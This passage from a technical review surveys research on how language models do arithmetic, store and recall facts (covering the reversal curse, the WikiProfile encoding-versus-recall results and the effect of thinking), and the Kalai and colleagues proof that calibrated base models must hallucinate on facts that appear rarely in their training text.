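*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found that four language models, including Llama 3 8B, do arithmetic in a way that falls between recalling memorised sums and following a single algorithm. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to complete short calculations correctly, and most of these neurons followed simple rules. For "226 − 68 =", one neuron responds because the result is between 150 and 180, and it makes the numbers in that range more likely. Other neurons respond to features such as whether the first number is even. Each rule makes the correct answer, 158,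 slightly more likely, and together they usually make it the most likely answer.

Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". When they switched off all the neurons that followed one rule, accuracy on the calculations that rule covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent. They describe the rules as memorised, but a rule for every result between 150 and 180 is a narrow procedure rather than a memorised sum. It gives part of the answer to thousands of calculations, including ones the model has never encountered. The researchers chose the categories of rule themselves, and note that models which process each digit separately might work differently.

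In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found a more orderly method in three models, two of which Nikankin and colleagues had also studied. The models represent a number partly by its position on several circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. To add two numbers, they add the angles. On the circle that repeats every 10, each unit takes up 36 degrees, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 8 is at 288. These add up to 540 degrees, which is a full turn plus 180, the position of 5, the last digit of 15. On the circle that repeats every 100, the angles are 25.2 and 28.8 degrees, and their total of 54 is the position of 15. When the researchers replaced a model's internal values with ones calculated from this pattern, the new values had most of the original values' effect on the answer, which is good evidence that the model uses the circles to add.

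*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that exact calculation relies on a small set of general-purpose components. The researchers found 28 neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, about 0.2 per cent of that layer's feed-forward neurons, that help to add numbers in plain sums and in questions about months, weekdays and hours. Asked which month is six months after August, the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. When the researchers copied its internal result for "6 + 8 =" into an unrelated question about months, it tended to answer "February". When they copied results from questions about months into plain sums, it gave the expected number in over 60 per cent of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high.

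These neurons carry out a procedure, because they work for different numbers and kinds of question. But most ordinary text requires no addition, so the directions these neurons depend on should be fairly flat on average. An edit that deletes flat directions would therefore damage addition along with memorised passages. On this explanation, flat directions are those the model rarely uses, whether they hold memories or parts of procedures.

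A simple linear model from Bernstein and colleagues shows how a useful but weak feature can get lost among memorised details. The model learns from r informative features and d "barcode" features, which are random numbers that can identify individual training examples. Each barcode feature has a variance of 1. With n training examples, an informative feature becomes mixed up with the barcodes if its variance is below

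1 + √(d / (n − r))

With 100 barcode features and n − r = 400, the threshold is 1.5. Deleting the flat directions would also remove useful information from any feature with a variance below 1.5. When few of the labels are wrong, the model does best by keeping every direction.

*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) also gives indirect support to the idea that models have separate machinery for arithmetic. It compared the components that five models use for simple language and arithmetic tasks and found no clear evidence that the two kinds of task share a circuit, though it used only one method to identify these components.

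BalancedSubnet, a rival edit that Merullo and colleagues tested, also suggests that arithmetic and recitation can be separated. It uses a list of passages to forget and learns which parameters to switch off. The edit reduced recitation of the training passages to 6.0 per cent but left the GSM8K score at 61.0 per cent and closed-book TriviaQA at 76.6 per cent. This would be surprising if the model used the same weights for arithmetic as for memorised passages. However, the edited model still recited 60 per cent of the quotations, and it often responded to other memorised passages by repeating the word "measure". BalancedSubnet may have taught the model to produce nonsense when it recognised a memorised passage, without removing the passage from its weights.

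The different accounts of addition may partly describe the same neurons. Feucht and colleagues' 28 neurons fall into groups that respond to different repeating patterns in the sum. A neuron that tracks the last digit could also count as one of Nikankin and colleagues' rules. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) lists further candidate accounts, including symbolic pattern matching and separate pathways for approximate and exact calculation.

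Narrow but general machinery is the more convincing explanation for most of the damage, but none of these experiments identified the addition neurons in OLMo-2 and tested whether the curvature edit removed them. The model may also have memorised some common sums. Its answer of 220 to the sheep problem could come from losing a memorised sum or from damage to the machinery for addition.

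## Facts that are stored but not recalled

When a model gets a closed-book question wrong, the fact may be missing from its parameters, or it may be stored there but not recalled in response to that question. The wrong answer looks the same in both cases. Researchers can tell the two cases apart most easily in small experiments where they control all of the model's training data.

### Biographies in one wording and in several

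Before they measured capacity, Allen-Zhu and Li tested recall using six-sentence biographies of 100,000 invented people. One invented person, Anya Briar Forger, was born on 2 October 1996, grew up in Princeton, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta in Menlo Park. They trained small models on all the biographies, fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people, and tested them on the other half. The models could learn the question format from fine-tuning, but the answers about the second half could come only from the biographies.

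Models trained on one biography per person learned the text almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each detail correctly over 99 per cent of the time, but they answered only 9.7 per cent of the questions correctly. They did best on birth dates, at 33 per cent, because the date came straight after the name in every biography. A larger model trained on the biographies 1,350 times did no better. Accuracy rose to 96.6 per cent when each person had five biographies with different wording and sentence order.

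Rewording alone raised accuracy only to 41 per cent. Shuffling the same six sentences into five different orders, with no rewording, raised it to 70 per cent. Order matters because it determines what the model can use to predict each detail. In a fixed biography, Anya's employer always comes after her birth date, home town, university and subject. The model can learn to predict "Meta" from all of those details together, and it can lower its loss without learning to rely on her name alone. But a question contains only her name. If some versions of the biography mention the employer first, the model has only the name to predict it from, so it has to learn to connect the two.

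Allen-Zhu and Li checked this explanation by training a simple classifier to predict the employer from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. With one fixed biography per person, the classifier was right about 2 per cent of the time until the word just before the employer, where it was almost always right. With five shuffled versions of each biography, it was almost always right as soon as the model had read the person's name.

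Variety therefore matters far more for recall than for storage. In the capacity experiments, models given one fixed biography per person stored only slightly less than models given varied ones. When Allen-Zhu and Li reworded the biographies of only some people, whom they call celebrities, the models also got better at answering questions about everyone else. Web pages about famous people may likewise help models recall facts about obscure people.

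### Later work on why variety helps

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, tested whether the result holds for real documents. They trained OLMo-2 further on different versions of 36 computer science papers, court opinions and medical case reports that it could not have seen before, keeping the number of tokens equal. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's percentage accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

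| Training text | Facts stated in the document | Conclusions that need inference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 41.3 |
| The original, repeated | 37.2 | 42.1 |
| The original and nine paraphrases | 37.5 | 41.7 |
| The above plus a blog post, a textbook chapter and a question-and-answer page | 40.3 | 49.2 |
| Only the blog post, textbook chapter and question-and-answer page | 42.3 | 50.9 |

Paraphrasing made almost no difference here. Lee and colleagues found that it helps only when the model updates its parameters after small batches of text, which they suggest is one reason earlier studies disagreed. Explaining the same content in another form helped more, even though those versions contained the exact phrases the tests looked for less often than the originals did. The model trained only on the new forms was worse at predicting the original's wording but better at choosing the right answer.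 All the gains are small compared with the jump from 9.7 to 96.6 per cent with the biographies, so rewording probably helps less than it did there when a model already knows a lot and is reading complicated text.

A model may recall a fact when asked for it directly but be unable to use it in other ways. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) taught models pairs of facts, such as which gene is expressed in embryos and which drug targets that gene. They then asked questions that combined the two facts, such as which drug targets the gene expressed in embryos. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model recalled 99.6 per cent of the single facts but answered only 12.4 per cent of the combined questions correctly.

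The researchers then copied the model's internal representation of the first name in the question from one layer into another. This added no outside information, but accuracy rose to 50.4 per cent. They chose the layers that worked best, so the result measures what the model contained and is not a practical fix. They suggest that fine-tuning often stores a new fact in layers that the second step of the reasoning can't use. A training method that aligns the two sets of layers nearly doubled Qwen2.5's accuracy on the combined questions.

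Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, found a similar difference among facts from ordinary pretraining. They gave each continent an arbitrary animal, then taught models the animals for some places without revealing the rule. A model that learned to pair Paris with a crab should also pair Munich with a crab if it can build on its knowledge that both are in Europe. Success depended less on how well models recalled the original facts than on whether a simple classifier could read those facts from the representation of the place's name. Across 70 relations, the correlation between the classifier's accuracy and success on new places was between 0.87 and 0.92 in each of eleven models. It was still at least 0.70 after they controlled for recall, the size of the relation and how often the names appear in training text. Mehri and Schütze use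 the term "inert" for facts that a model can recall but can't build on.

### The reversal curse

A model can also fail to recall a fact because the question reverses the fact's usual order. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) report that GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. When they asked it about the parents of 1,000 celebrities, it succeeded 79 per cent of the time. They then used the resulting pairs to ask for the celebrity, given the parent. GPT-4 succeeded for only 33 per cent of these, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as success.

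Next-token prediction explains the failure. The sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" trains a model to predict her name after his, but not his name after hers. Texts that name the mother first are much rarer.

Llama base models were also much better at naming the parent than the child, and they had none of the post-training that might have made GPT-4 less likely to discuss private individuals. For a more direct test, Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented people, so that they controlled all the training text about these people. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, always with the name and description in the same order. When the description came first in training, the model supplied the name from the description 96.7 per cent of the time. When the name came first, the model never supplied it, and the right name was no more probable than a random one, so rewording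 without changing the order did not help with reversed questions.

Models can reverse a fact when it is in the prompt. If GPT-4 reads that A is B, it can conclude that B is A. It has learned the procedure for reversing a statement but can't reliably apply it to statements stored only in its parameters.

Training on web-scale text does not remove the reversal curse. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, attribute this to Zipf's law, under which a few items account for most occurrences. Most facts are rare, and a rare fact may never appear in the other order. The researchers propose training on each text backwards as well as forwards, keeping names intact. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) describes additions to the training data that do not require reversing any text. With these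 additions, a model with 1 billion parameters answered 50 per cent of reversed questions correctly.

### Ten questions about each fact

These experiments show that models can fail to recall facts they have stored, but not how often this happens in the models people use. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, estimated this for 13 models with a test called WikiProfile, which asks ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Two questions test whether a model has encoded the fact, four test whether it knows the fact, and the other four are multiple-choice versions of the four knowledge questions.

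One fact concerns the Scottish band Love and Money. According to its Wikipedia page, three former members of Friends Again formed the band with the bassist Bobby Paterson. In the first encoding test, the model receives the page's text up to just before Paterson's name and has to continue it. In the second, it receives nearly the same text, followed by a question about the bassist. The four knowledge questions come without the passage. The answer to two of them is the bassist, and the answer to the other two is the band. Each pair has one question worded much like Wikipedia and one worded conversationally.

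The model answers every question eight times, and a second model marks the answers. The grade of a question q is

g(q) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

A model encodes a fact if g(q) is above 0.5 for at least one of the two encoding tests. It knows the fact if g(q) is above 0.5 for all four knowledge questions. Calderon and colleagues ran the knowledge questions with and without thinking, in which the model writes intermediate text before answering. They ran the encoding tests only without thinking, to limit the chance that a model would work out the answer instead of retrieving it.

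Each fact falls into one of five profiles based on the results. The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and two sizes of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google.

| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without thinking | 61.6 | 72.2 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 21.5 | 14.9 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
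| Recall failure | Yes | No | 12.2 | 10.9 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 4.0 | 1.6 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. With thinking, these and similar models recalled 40 to 65 per cent of the encoded facts that they could not recall directly, but at most 20 per cent of the facts they had not encoded. In the Gemma family, larger models encoded far more facts, but the share of facts that they encoded but could not recall was also higher.

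Most of these failures were false answers. Fewer than 5 per cent of responses were incomplete answers or refusals, partly because the prompts asked for only the answer.

Recall was worst for rare facts. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-visited fifth of pages with facts from the most-visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5 per cent of the rare facts and 99.5 per cent of the popular ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3 per cent of the rare ones and 84.6 per cent of the popular ones. Thinking raised recall by 20 percentage points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones.

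Reversed questions were also harder. GPT-5 answered both direct questions for 82.9 per cent of the facts it had encoded, and both reversed questions for 74 per cent. Thinking narrowed that gap from 9 points to 2. In the multiple-choice versions, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the models they were easier. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models store the link in both directions but can't always produce the answer. Conversational phrasing made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons. Variety in the training text matters a great deal, but once a model can recall a fact, it seems to handle different phrasings of the question.

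### What thinking adds

Writing out steps helps with a long calculation, but it is less obvious why thinking would help with a question like "Where did Oasis play their first show?", which has no steps. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking made answers more consistently correct in models trained to think. This rules out more varied answers, which give several attempts a better chance of including a right one, as the main explanation for those models. By contrast, the Gemma models, which were only instructed to reason step by step, got at least one right answer more often but were less consistent.

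Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found that thinking helps in two ways, one of which is by allowing extra computation. They replaced the text that Gemini 2.5 Flash generates while thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on SimpleQA Verified, a corrected set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, rose from 20.6 per cent without thinking to 26.2 per cent with the filler. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so the benefit comes from the computation that the additional tokens allow. Performance declined when the filler ran beyond about 2,000 tokens.

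Thinking can also help a model recall a fact by first recalling related ones. With thinking off, the model wrongly named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly reached Birendra. It also answered correctly with thinking off when the prompt included the facts it had recalled, without the statement that Birendra was the tenth. It failed when filler of the same length replaced those facts. Listing a dynasty to find its tenth member is a procedure because it works for any dynasty the model can list, while repeating "Let me think." is harder to describe as a procedure.

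The intermediate text can also contain false facts. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4 per cent of final answers were right when every fact in that text was true, compared with 26.4 per cent when at least one was false. The difference remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question, which suggests that it was not only due to hard questions causing both kinds of error. Keeping only the attempts whose facts were all true would have raised accuracy from 27.9 to 31.3 per cent, but checking those facts required a search engine, which could be used to find the answer directly.

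Developers may be able to train models to recall stored facts better. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models don't, by default, reason as well as they can about factual questions, and that reinforcement learning can improve this reasoning. Most such training has used mathematics and code, where the useful intermediate steps differ from those that help with recalling facts.

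### How much of the fact is there

The gap between encoding and knowing results partly from how they are defined. A fact counts as encoded after one success out of two, but as known only if the model answers all four questions correctly, two of which are reversed. By that standard, GPT-5 failed to recall about 35 per cent of the facts it had encoded, compared with about 17 per cent on direct questions alone. The lower figure is still large, and it better reflects how often someone asking an ordinary question would encounter the problem.

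If a model can supply a name only at the end of a particular paragraph, it is also debatable whether that counts as knowledge. Some people can complete a line of a song but can't say what the song is about. Calderon and colleagues avoid the word "knowledge" and call such facts "encoded", which implies only that the parameters contain something that makes the right completion likely.

It is less clear how much the models store, because a model may be able to guess a fact from the passage it is given. The passages have a median length of 100 words, and one that gives a band's city, decade and former members narrows down who its bassist could be. The researchers tried to exclude facts that a reader could guess, and the smallest Gemma model encoded only 14 per cent of the facts, so simple guessing can't be enough to produce most of them. But a larger model has learned more about Scottish bands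 and can make better guesses. Testing models on passages about events after their training cut-off would show how often such guesses succeed.

Answering reversed questions correctly in multiple-choice form is also weak evidence that a model has stored the link in both directions. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six open models definitions and asked for the words. For 15 to 29 per cent of the English words, the models failed in all 21 attempts, but they could pick most of these words from four options. The researchers then replaced the right answer with a wrong word that also fitted the definition, and the models chose it in 28 to 41 per cent of cases. A similar problem affects *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), which reports that fine-tuning on a specialised subject cut a model's TriviaQA score from 65 to 44 per cent while two multiple-choice scores held steady.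 Those multiple-choice tests also covered different facts from TriviaQA.

Small hints are a better test, because the model still has to produce most of the answer. In one example, Xia and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 72B a definition that described a country managing its international relations without consulting others. The model answered "isolationism" all 21 times. When told that the word began with "u", it answered "unilateralism" all 20 times. Across the English words that the models had failed to name, giving the right first letter raised the success rate by 50 percentage points compared with simply trying again, and giving a wrong letter lowered it.

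Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, did something similar with trivia questions. When the right answer had at least two tokens, they supplied the first. This corrected 40 to 50 per cent of the errors in 13 of 16 models, and a smaller share in the three weakest. Supplying a plausible but wrong token lowered accuracy in the models where they tried it. The models also continued a correct first token more confidently than an incorrect one of the same type to which they had assigned equal probability, which suggests that they partly recognised the correct one.

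A hint still supplies information. A first letter can carry up to 4.7 bits (log₂ 26), and a first token may be a whole first name. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate retrieving a word from searching for one that fits both the definition and the letter. Sok and colleagues' results suggest that the distinction is a matter of degree. The hint corrected about two thirds of the errors where the right first token had been the model's second to fifth choice, but under a third where it had ranked below 1,000th.

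Partial storage would explain this well. Tan and colleagues' adapter, for example, stored only part of a number it had seen once. Suppose a model has stored 6 bits about a bassist's name, enough to choose among 64 candidates. If a Wikipedia passage narrows the field to 50 names, the model can complete the sentence. If a short question leaves 2,000 names open, the model can't answer, because choosing among them takes about 11 bits. WikiProfile would count the fact as encoded but not recalled, although the parameters never held all of it. Other facts in that category may also be only partly stored, but this can't explain every case, because a model that recalls a fact after thinking usually has no new information from outside. The 95 to 98 per cent is therefore an upper estimate of how many facts the models have stored in full.

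### Wikipedia and the rest of the web

Calderon and colleagues chose facts that models were likely to have encoded, because otherwise they could not have measured encoding in small models. All the facts come from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages, which developers tend to include in training data and other websites often repeat. Even the least visited fifth of these pages are well documented compared with most of the web. A result close to 100 per cent on these facts therefore does not mean that models have encoded nearly everything they read.

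Scores are much lower on harder questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash encoded 91 per cent of the WikiProfile facts and recalled 65 per cent with thinking, but it answered only 28 per cent of SimpleQA Verified correctly. SimpleQA Verified has no encoding test, so it is unclear how many of the other 72 per cent were encoded but not recalled and how many were not encoded at all. There is some evidence from the obscure-fact probes, which even very large models often fail, because thinking did not help in the most obscure tier. Since thinking mostly recovers encoded facts, many of the facts in that tier are probably not encoded.

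The results are therefore compatible. Models recall the most repeated facts easily, store many less prominent ones but recall them only in response to some questions, and never store many of the rarest. Larger models store more of the rarest facts, as the Gemma family shows.

The argument about hallucination began with the claim that pretraining captures general patterns well and many particular facts poorly. The poorly captured facts include some that a model stores but can't readily use, as well as some it never stores. The proportions vary greatly between models. Of the Wikipedia facts that Gemma 3 1B could not supply even with thinking, 87 per cent were encoding failures, meaning the model had not stored them. For GPT-5 the figure was 25 per cent, so adding more Wikipedia facts to its parameters would do little for the other 75 per cent.

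The next step of the argument also has to change, because it covers only questions about missing facts. A model can also give an answer that fits a plausible pattern instead of a fact it has stored. "Isolationism" is the right kind of word for the definition, just as DeepSeek-V3's three wrong birthdays were the right kind of answer, but the model produced the correct word once it was given a single letter. In such cases, thinking for longer may prevent the false answer without any new facts.

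## The proof that base models must guess at arbitrary facts

Even a model that could recall everything it had stored would still be asked about facts its training text never mentioned. Kalai and colleagues proved that a base model that predicts text well must produce some false statements about such facts, whatever its size or architecture. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had proved an earlier version that did not cover prompts or abstentions. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) restated the later proof in *Nature*. This proof is the most exact form of the claim that pretraining captures general patterns well and many particular facts poorly, though it establishes only the part about facts. For patterns, it shows that the statistics of prediction don't force errors, but it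 doesn't guarantee that a model will learn the patterns.

The result needs a proof because some language models never err, such as one that always outputs "I don't know" or one that recites random pages from an error-free training set. Pretraining would not produce either of these, because both are bad at predicting new text. A model that exactly matched the distribution of true text would also make no errors, but training it would take an impossible amount of data. The proof therefore has to show that predicting text well from a limited sample conflicts with avoiding falsehoods.

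The proof doesn't depend on models writing one token at a time. Kalai and colleagues attribute the errors to fitting the distribution of text at all. People sometimes blame hallucination on word-by-word generation, since a model that has already written "Adam Kalai was born on" has to continue with a date. Kalai and colleagues reply that human speakers also produce one word at a time, and that any probability distribution over whole documents can be rewritten as a series of next-word predictions.

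### From writing statements to judging them

The proof compares writing statements with judging whether they are valid. It starts with a set of plausible statements, of which V are valid and E are errors. In a hypothetical test, half the items are valid statements, drawn in proportion to how often they occur in the training text, and half are errors, drawn uniformly at random. A classifier has to label each item as valid or not.

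Any language model can take this test, because it gives every statement a probability. Kalai and colleagues accept a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, and reject it otherwise. They then prove that

generation error rate ≥ 2 × classification error rate − V/E − δ

The term V/E is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The term δ is the difference between the share of accepted statements in the model's output and their share in the training text. Kalai and colleagues use it to measure miscalibration.

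The factor of 2 comes from the make-up of the test. An error that the classifier wrongly accepts makes up only 1/(2E) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/E, because the classifier accepts only responses above that threshold. Each such error therefore adds at least twice as much to the generation error rate as to the classification error rate.

Suppose instead that the classifier wrongly rejects valid statements that make up 40 per cent of the training text. These statements make up 20 per cent of the test, since valid items fill only half of it. The model must generate rejected statements 40 per cent of the time, give or take δ. Each rejected statement has a probability of at most 1/E, so the valid ones can account for no more than V/E of the model's output. The rest of that 40 per cent must be errors.

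The bound can be close to the true error rate, as a small example shows. Suppose the training distribution consists of birthday statements about 1,000 people, all mentioned equally often. A model has learned 500 of the birthdays and spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates for each of the other people. There are 364,000 possible errors. The classifier accepts the 500 known birthdays, which each have a probability of 1/1,000, and rejects every statement about the other people, each of which has a probability of 1/365,000. It therefore wrongly rejects half the valid statements, or a quarter of the test. Known birthdays make up half of both the training text and the model's output, so δ is zero. The bound is 2 × 0.25 − 1,000/364,000, or 49.7 per cent. The model's true error rate is 49.9 per cent, because it guesses half the time and is wrong on 364 guesses out of 365.

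### Why pretraining favours calibration

The bound is informative only if δ, which measures miscalibration, is small. The statistician A. P. Dawid used weather forecasts to illustrate calibration in 1982. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days for which the forecast was 30 per cent, and likewise for every other number. This doesn't require much skill, since someone who forecasts the yearly average chance of rain every day is also calibrated. Keeping δ small is easier still, because the model's output and the text have to match at only one threshold. A model that has learned nothing and gives every statement the same probability has a δ of zero.

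Kalai and colleagues show that the training loss pushes δ down. Take the statements the classifier accepts, multiply the model's probability for each by a factor s, and rescale all the probabilities so that they still add up to 1. If the accepted statements make up a share a of the text and a share b of the model's output, the average loss changes by

−a ln s + ln(1 − b + bs)

At s = 1 the slope of this expression is b − a, whose absolute value is δ. If δ is not zero, some small change in s will lower the loss, so training has not reached a minimum. Suppose accepted statements make up 60 per cent of the text but 70 per cent of the model's output. Scaling down their probabilities until the shares match lowers the loss by about 0.02 per statement. A network flexible enough to make this simple adjustment should find it in training.

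The argument concerns the average loss on fresh text from the same source. A model that reads the same pages hundreds of times can keep lowering its training loss by memorising them, and its calibration on other text may get worse. Developers of large models usually avoid this much repetition, so the argument is a reasonable approximation for their models.

There is less direct evidence. OpenAI found that the GPT-4 base model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right, and that the match was worse after reinforcement learning. But choosing between A, B, C and D is much simpler than generating statements. Kalai and Vempala define calibration over facts instead of tokens because a fact can be worded in a huge number of ways, and they acknowledge that calibration over facts may be infeasible to measure in a real model.

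Their definition also explains why hallucination was never a serious complaint about trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it and dominated in the 1980s and 1990s. These models are calibrated token by token, but they mostly wrote gibberish, which is not plausible enough to count as hallucination.

### Spelling, letter counting and birthdays

Kalai and colleagues use the comparison with classification to explain why models make some errors and not others. Researchers have studied the causes of classification errors for decades, and whatever makes a model misjudge statements should also make it write false ones.

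Spelling follows consistent patterns, so a good classifier can reject "Greatings. How kan eye help?" without having seen that sentence. The classification error is close to zero, so the bound does not make generation errors unavoidable.

Letter counting also follows a rule, and anyone who knows it can see that "There are 3 L's in SPELL" is false. Models have struggled with it because they receive words as tokens and not as individual letters. DeepSeek-V3, for example, miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK, which it receives as D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, counts reliably by first writing the word out letter by letter. Kalai and colleagues infer that the difficulty came from the model and not from missing information in the training text.

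The trigram model, which predicts each word from only the two words before it, is a precise example. Suppose it must complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". Both sentences stop at "out of", so the model must give them the same mixture of endings. If the two sentences are equally common, at least half its completions will be wrong, and more training text can't help. More generally, a model's rate of false output is at least twice the error rate of the best classifier that any setting of its parameters could provide, minus the same correction terms.

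Birthdays follow no pattern that a model could represent. If the training text never gave Colin Merivale's birthday, then "Colin Merivale's birthday is 8/29" looks as valid as the same sentence with the right date. No classifier can do better than chance on such statements, so a calibrated model has to guess.

Models make some factual errors because they lack the information, and others despite having access to it. Reasoning can't supply a birthday that was never published, but letter counting improved when models began to write out their steps. Errors in book and article references seem to be more like errors in letter counting. Publishers and authors want their work to be noticed, so most titles appear on several web pages, and a database built from the training text would list them correctly. Yet invented references have been among the most notorious hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues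 suggest that a neural network stores facts less reliably than a database does. Limited capacity and failures to recall encoded facts could both contribute, but this proof doesn't cover either of them.

### The singleton rate

Quantifying the birthday case requires an estimate of how many facts the training text left out. Alan Turing found a way to estimate this from the text itself, and I. J. Good published the method in 1953. If one mention is removed at random from a collection of birthday mentions, the chance that its fact appears nowhere else in the collection is exactly the share of mentions whose fact appears once. That share is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next mention will be of a birthday not yet in the collection.

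Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate:

sr = questions answered exactly once in the training data / N

N counts training examples, not distinct facts. Suppose a training set mentions Einstein's birthday five times, Marie Curie's three times, and the birthdays of two private people once each, in their obituaries. Two of the four birthdays are singletons, but the singleton rate is 2 in 10, or 20 per cent.

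The proof assumes that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a set of possible answers. If the training data never answered a question, the model's output can't depend on which answer is correct, so the correct answer can be treated as if it were drawn after training. The classifier built from the model's probabilities will therefore be wrong about half the time on these questions, whatever those probabilities are. Its errors on them amount to about half the share of questions that the training data left unanswered. Doubling that amount gives the full share, which the singleton rate estimates.

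With a probability of at least 99 per cent, the generation error rate satisfies

err ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where E is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, or 364 for birthdays.

Both papers illustrate this with the claim that if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20 per cent of birthday facts. But with a million examples, the formula gives a minimum of only 7.7 per cent, even if miscalibration is zero, because the term 2/364 subtracts 0.5 percentage points and the term with N subtracts 11.8.

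| Birthday examples in the training data | Lower bound on errors with 20% singletons and δ = 0 |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | None, since the formula is negative |
| 1 million | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% |

The lower bound becomes positive at about 330,000 examples and never exceeds 19.5 per cent. Kalai and colleagues also prove an upper bound by constructing a calibrated model that memorises every answer it has seen and guesses evenly otherwise. With ten billion examples, this model's error rate is at most 19.96 per cent. It is therefore accurate to say "about 20 per cent, given a very large sample", but "at least 20 per cent" is slightly too strong.

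In that construction, the model's errors all concern people whose birthdays never appeared in the training data. It gets every singleton right because it has memorised them, and the singletons are used only to estimate how many birthdays are missing. Real models are much worse at learning from one exposure, as Tan and colleagues found with their adapter. The error rate of a real base model should therefore be well above the bound, which is a minimum for an ideal learner.

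Kalai and Vempala's earlier theorem gives only a weak bound for birthdays, while the later proof works with just 364 wrong dates for each right one. At 99 per cent confidence, the earlier bound subtracts 300 times the ratio of facts to possible falsehoods. For birthdays that is 82 percentage points, which more than cancels a 20 per cent rate. Kalai and Vempala had in mind statements such as one about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday because of the reviews. The possible combinations of people, foods, places, days and reasons far outnumber the true ones, so the subtracted term is close to zero.

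More text would help only if it repeated facts often enough. Kalai and Vempala point out that when a few things are very common and most are rare, the share of distinct things that appear exactly once often stays constant as a collection grows. The singleton rate, however, is the number of facts that appear once divided by the total number of examples, so it can still fall as more examples repeat popular facts. Country capitals are an extreme case, with a singleton rate of about zero, so the theorem doesn't imply any errors about them.

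### How well the premises hold

The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, but web text does. This is the least worrying of its premises because models repeat some of the misconceptions they read, so false text should add to the errors the theorem predicts. The assumption is there to show that cleaning the data would not be enough to eliminate errors.

Adding statements of ignorance to the training text would not be enough either, because a calibrated model declines to answer as often as the writers of that text do, whether or not it knows the answer. People who write about a birthday usually know it. If writers on the web answer nine out of ten birthday questions and decline the tenth, the calibrated model in Kalai and colleagues' construction will also answer nine out of ten birthday questions about people it has never encountered, and its answers will almost always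 be wrong. This is some of the best support for the claim that nothing reliably stops a base model from answering.

The proof also requires each fact to have a single wording. Kalai and colleagues can arrange this by specifying a date format, and they expect more hallucinations when wordings vary. This may not hold for real models. Allen-Zhu and Li found that varied wording made facts far easier to recall, so variety in the training text could lower a network's error rate even though it makes the mathematics harder.

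Assuming that facts are independent of each other is a bigger idealisation. A name can suggest a decade of birth, and someone who eats the same lunch every day becomes predictable after a few reports. Kalai and Vempala accept that their assumptions may fail for facts with "a mild systematic component", and that such patterns could lower the rate of hallucination, but the size of the effect depends on how far the patterns narrow the choice. If a pattern cuts 365 possible dates to 30, a model that guesses evenly among those is wrong 96.7 per cent of the time instead of 99.7. BERT-large's guess of an Italian city for Conti's birthplace was similarly plausible, but wrong. A partial pattern would therefore have to be very informative to weaken the bound much.

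The proof also assumes that the examples are independent draws from one source, and developers violate this assumption when they remove duplicate pages. If five sites carry the same obituary and a filter keeps one copy, a fact in that obituary can become a singleton even though it was easy to come across. The singleton rate then overstates how many facts the text has missed. Kalai and Vempala's model also allows only one fact per document, and they concede that models might hallucinate less when trained on real documents, which can contain several facts.

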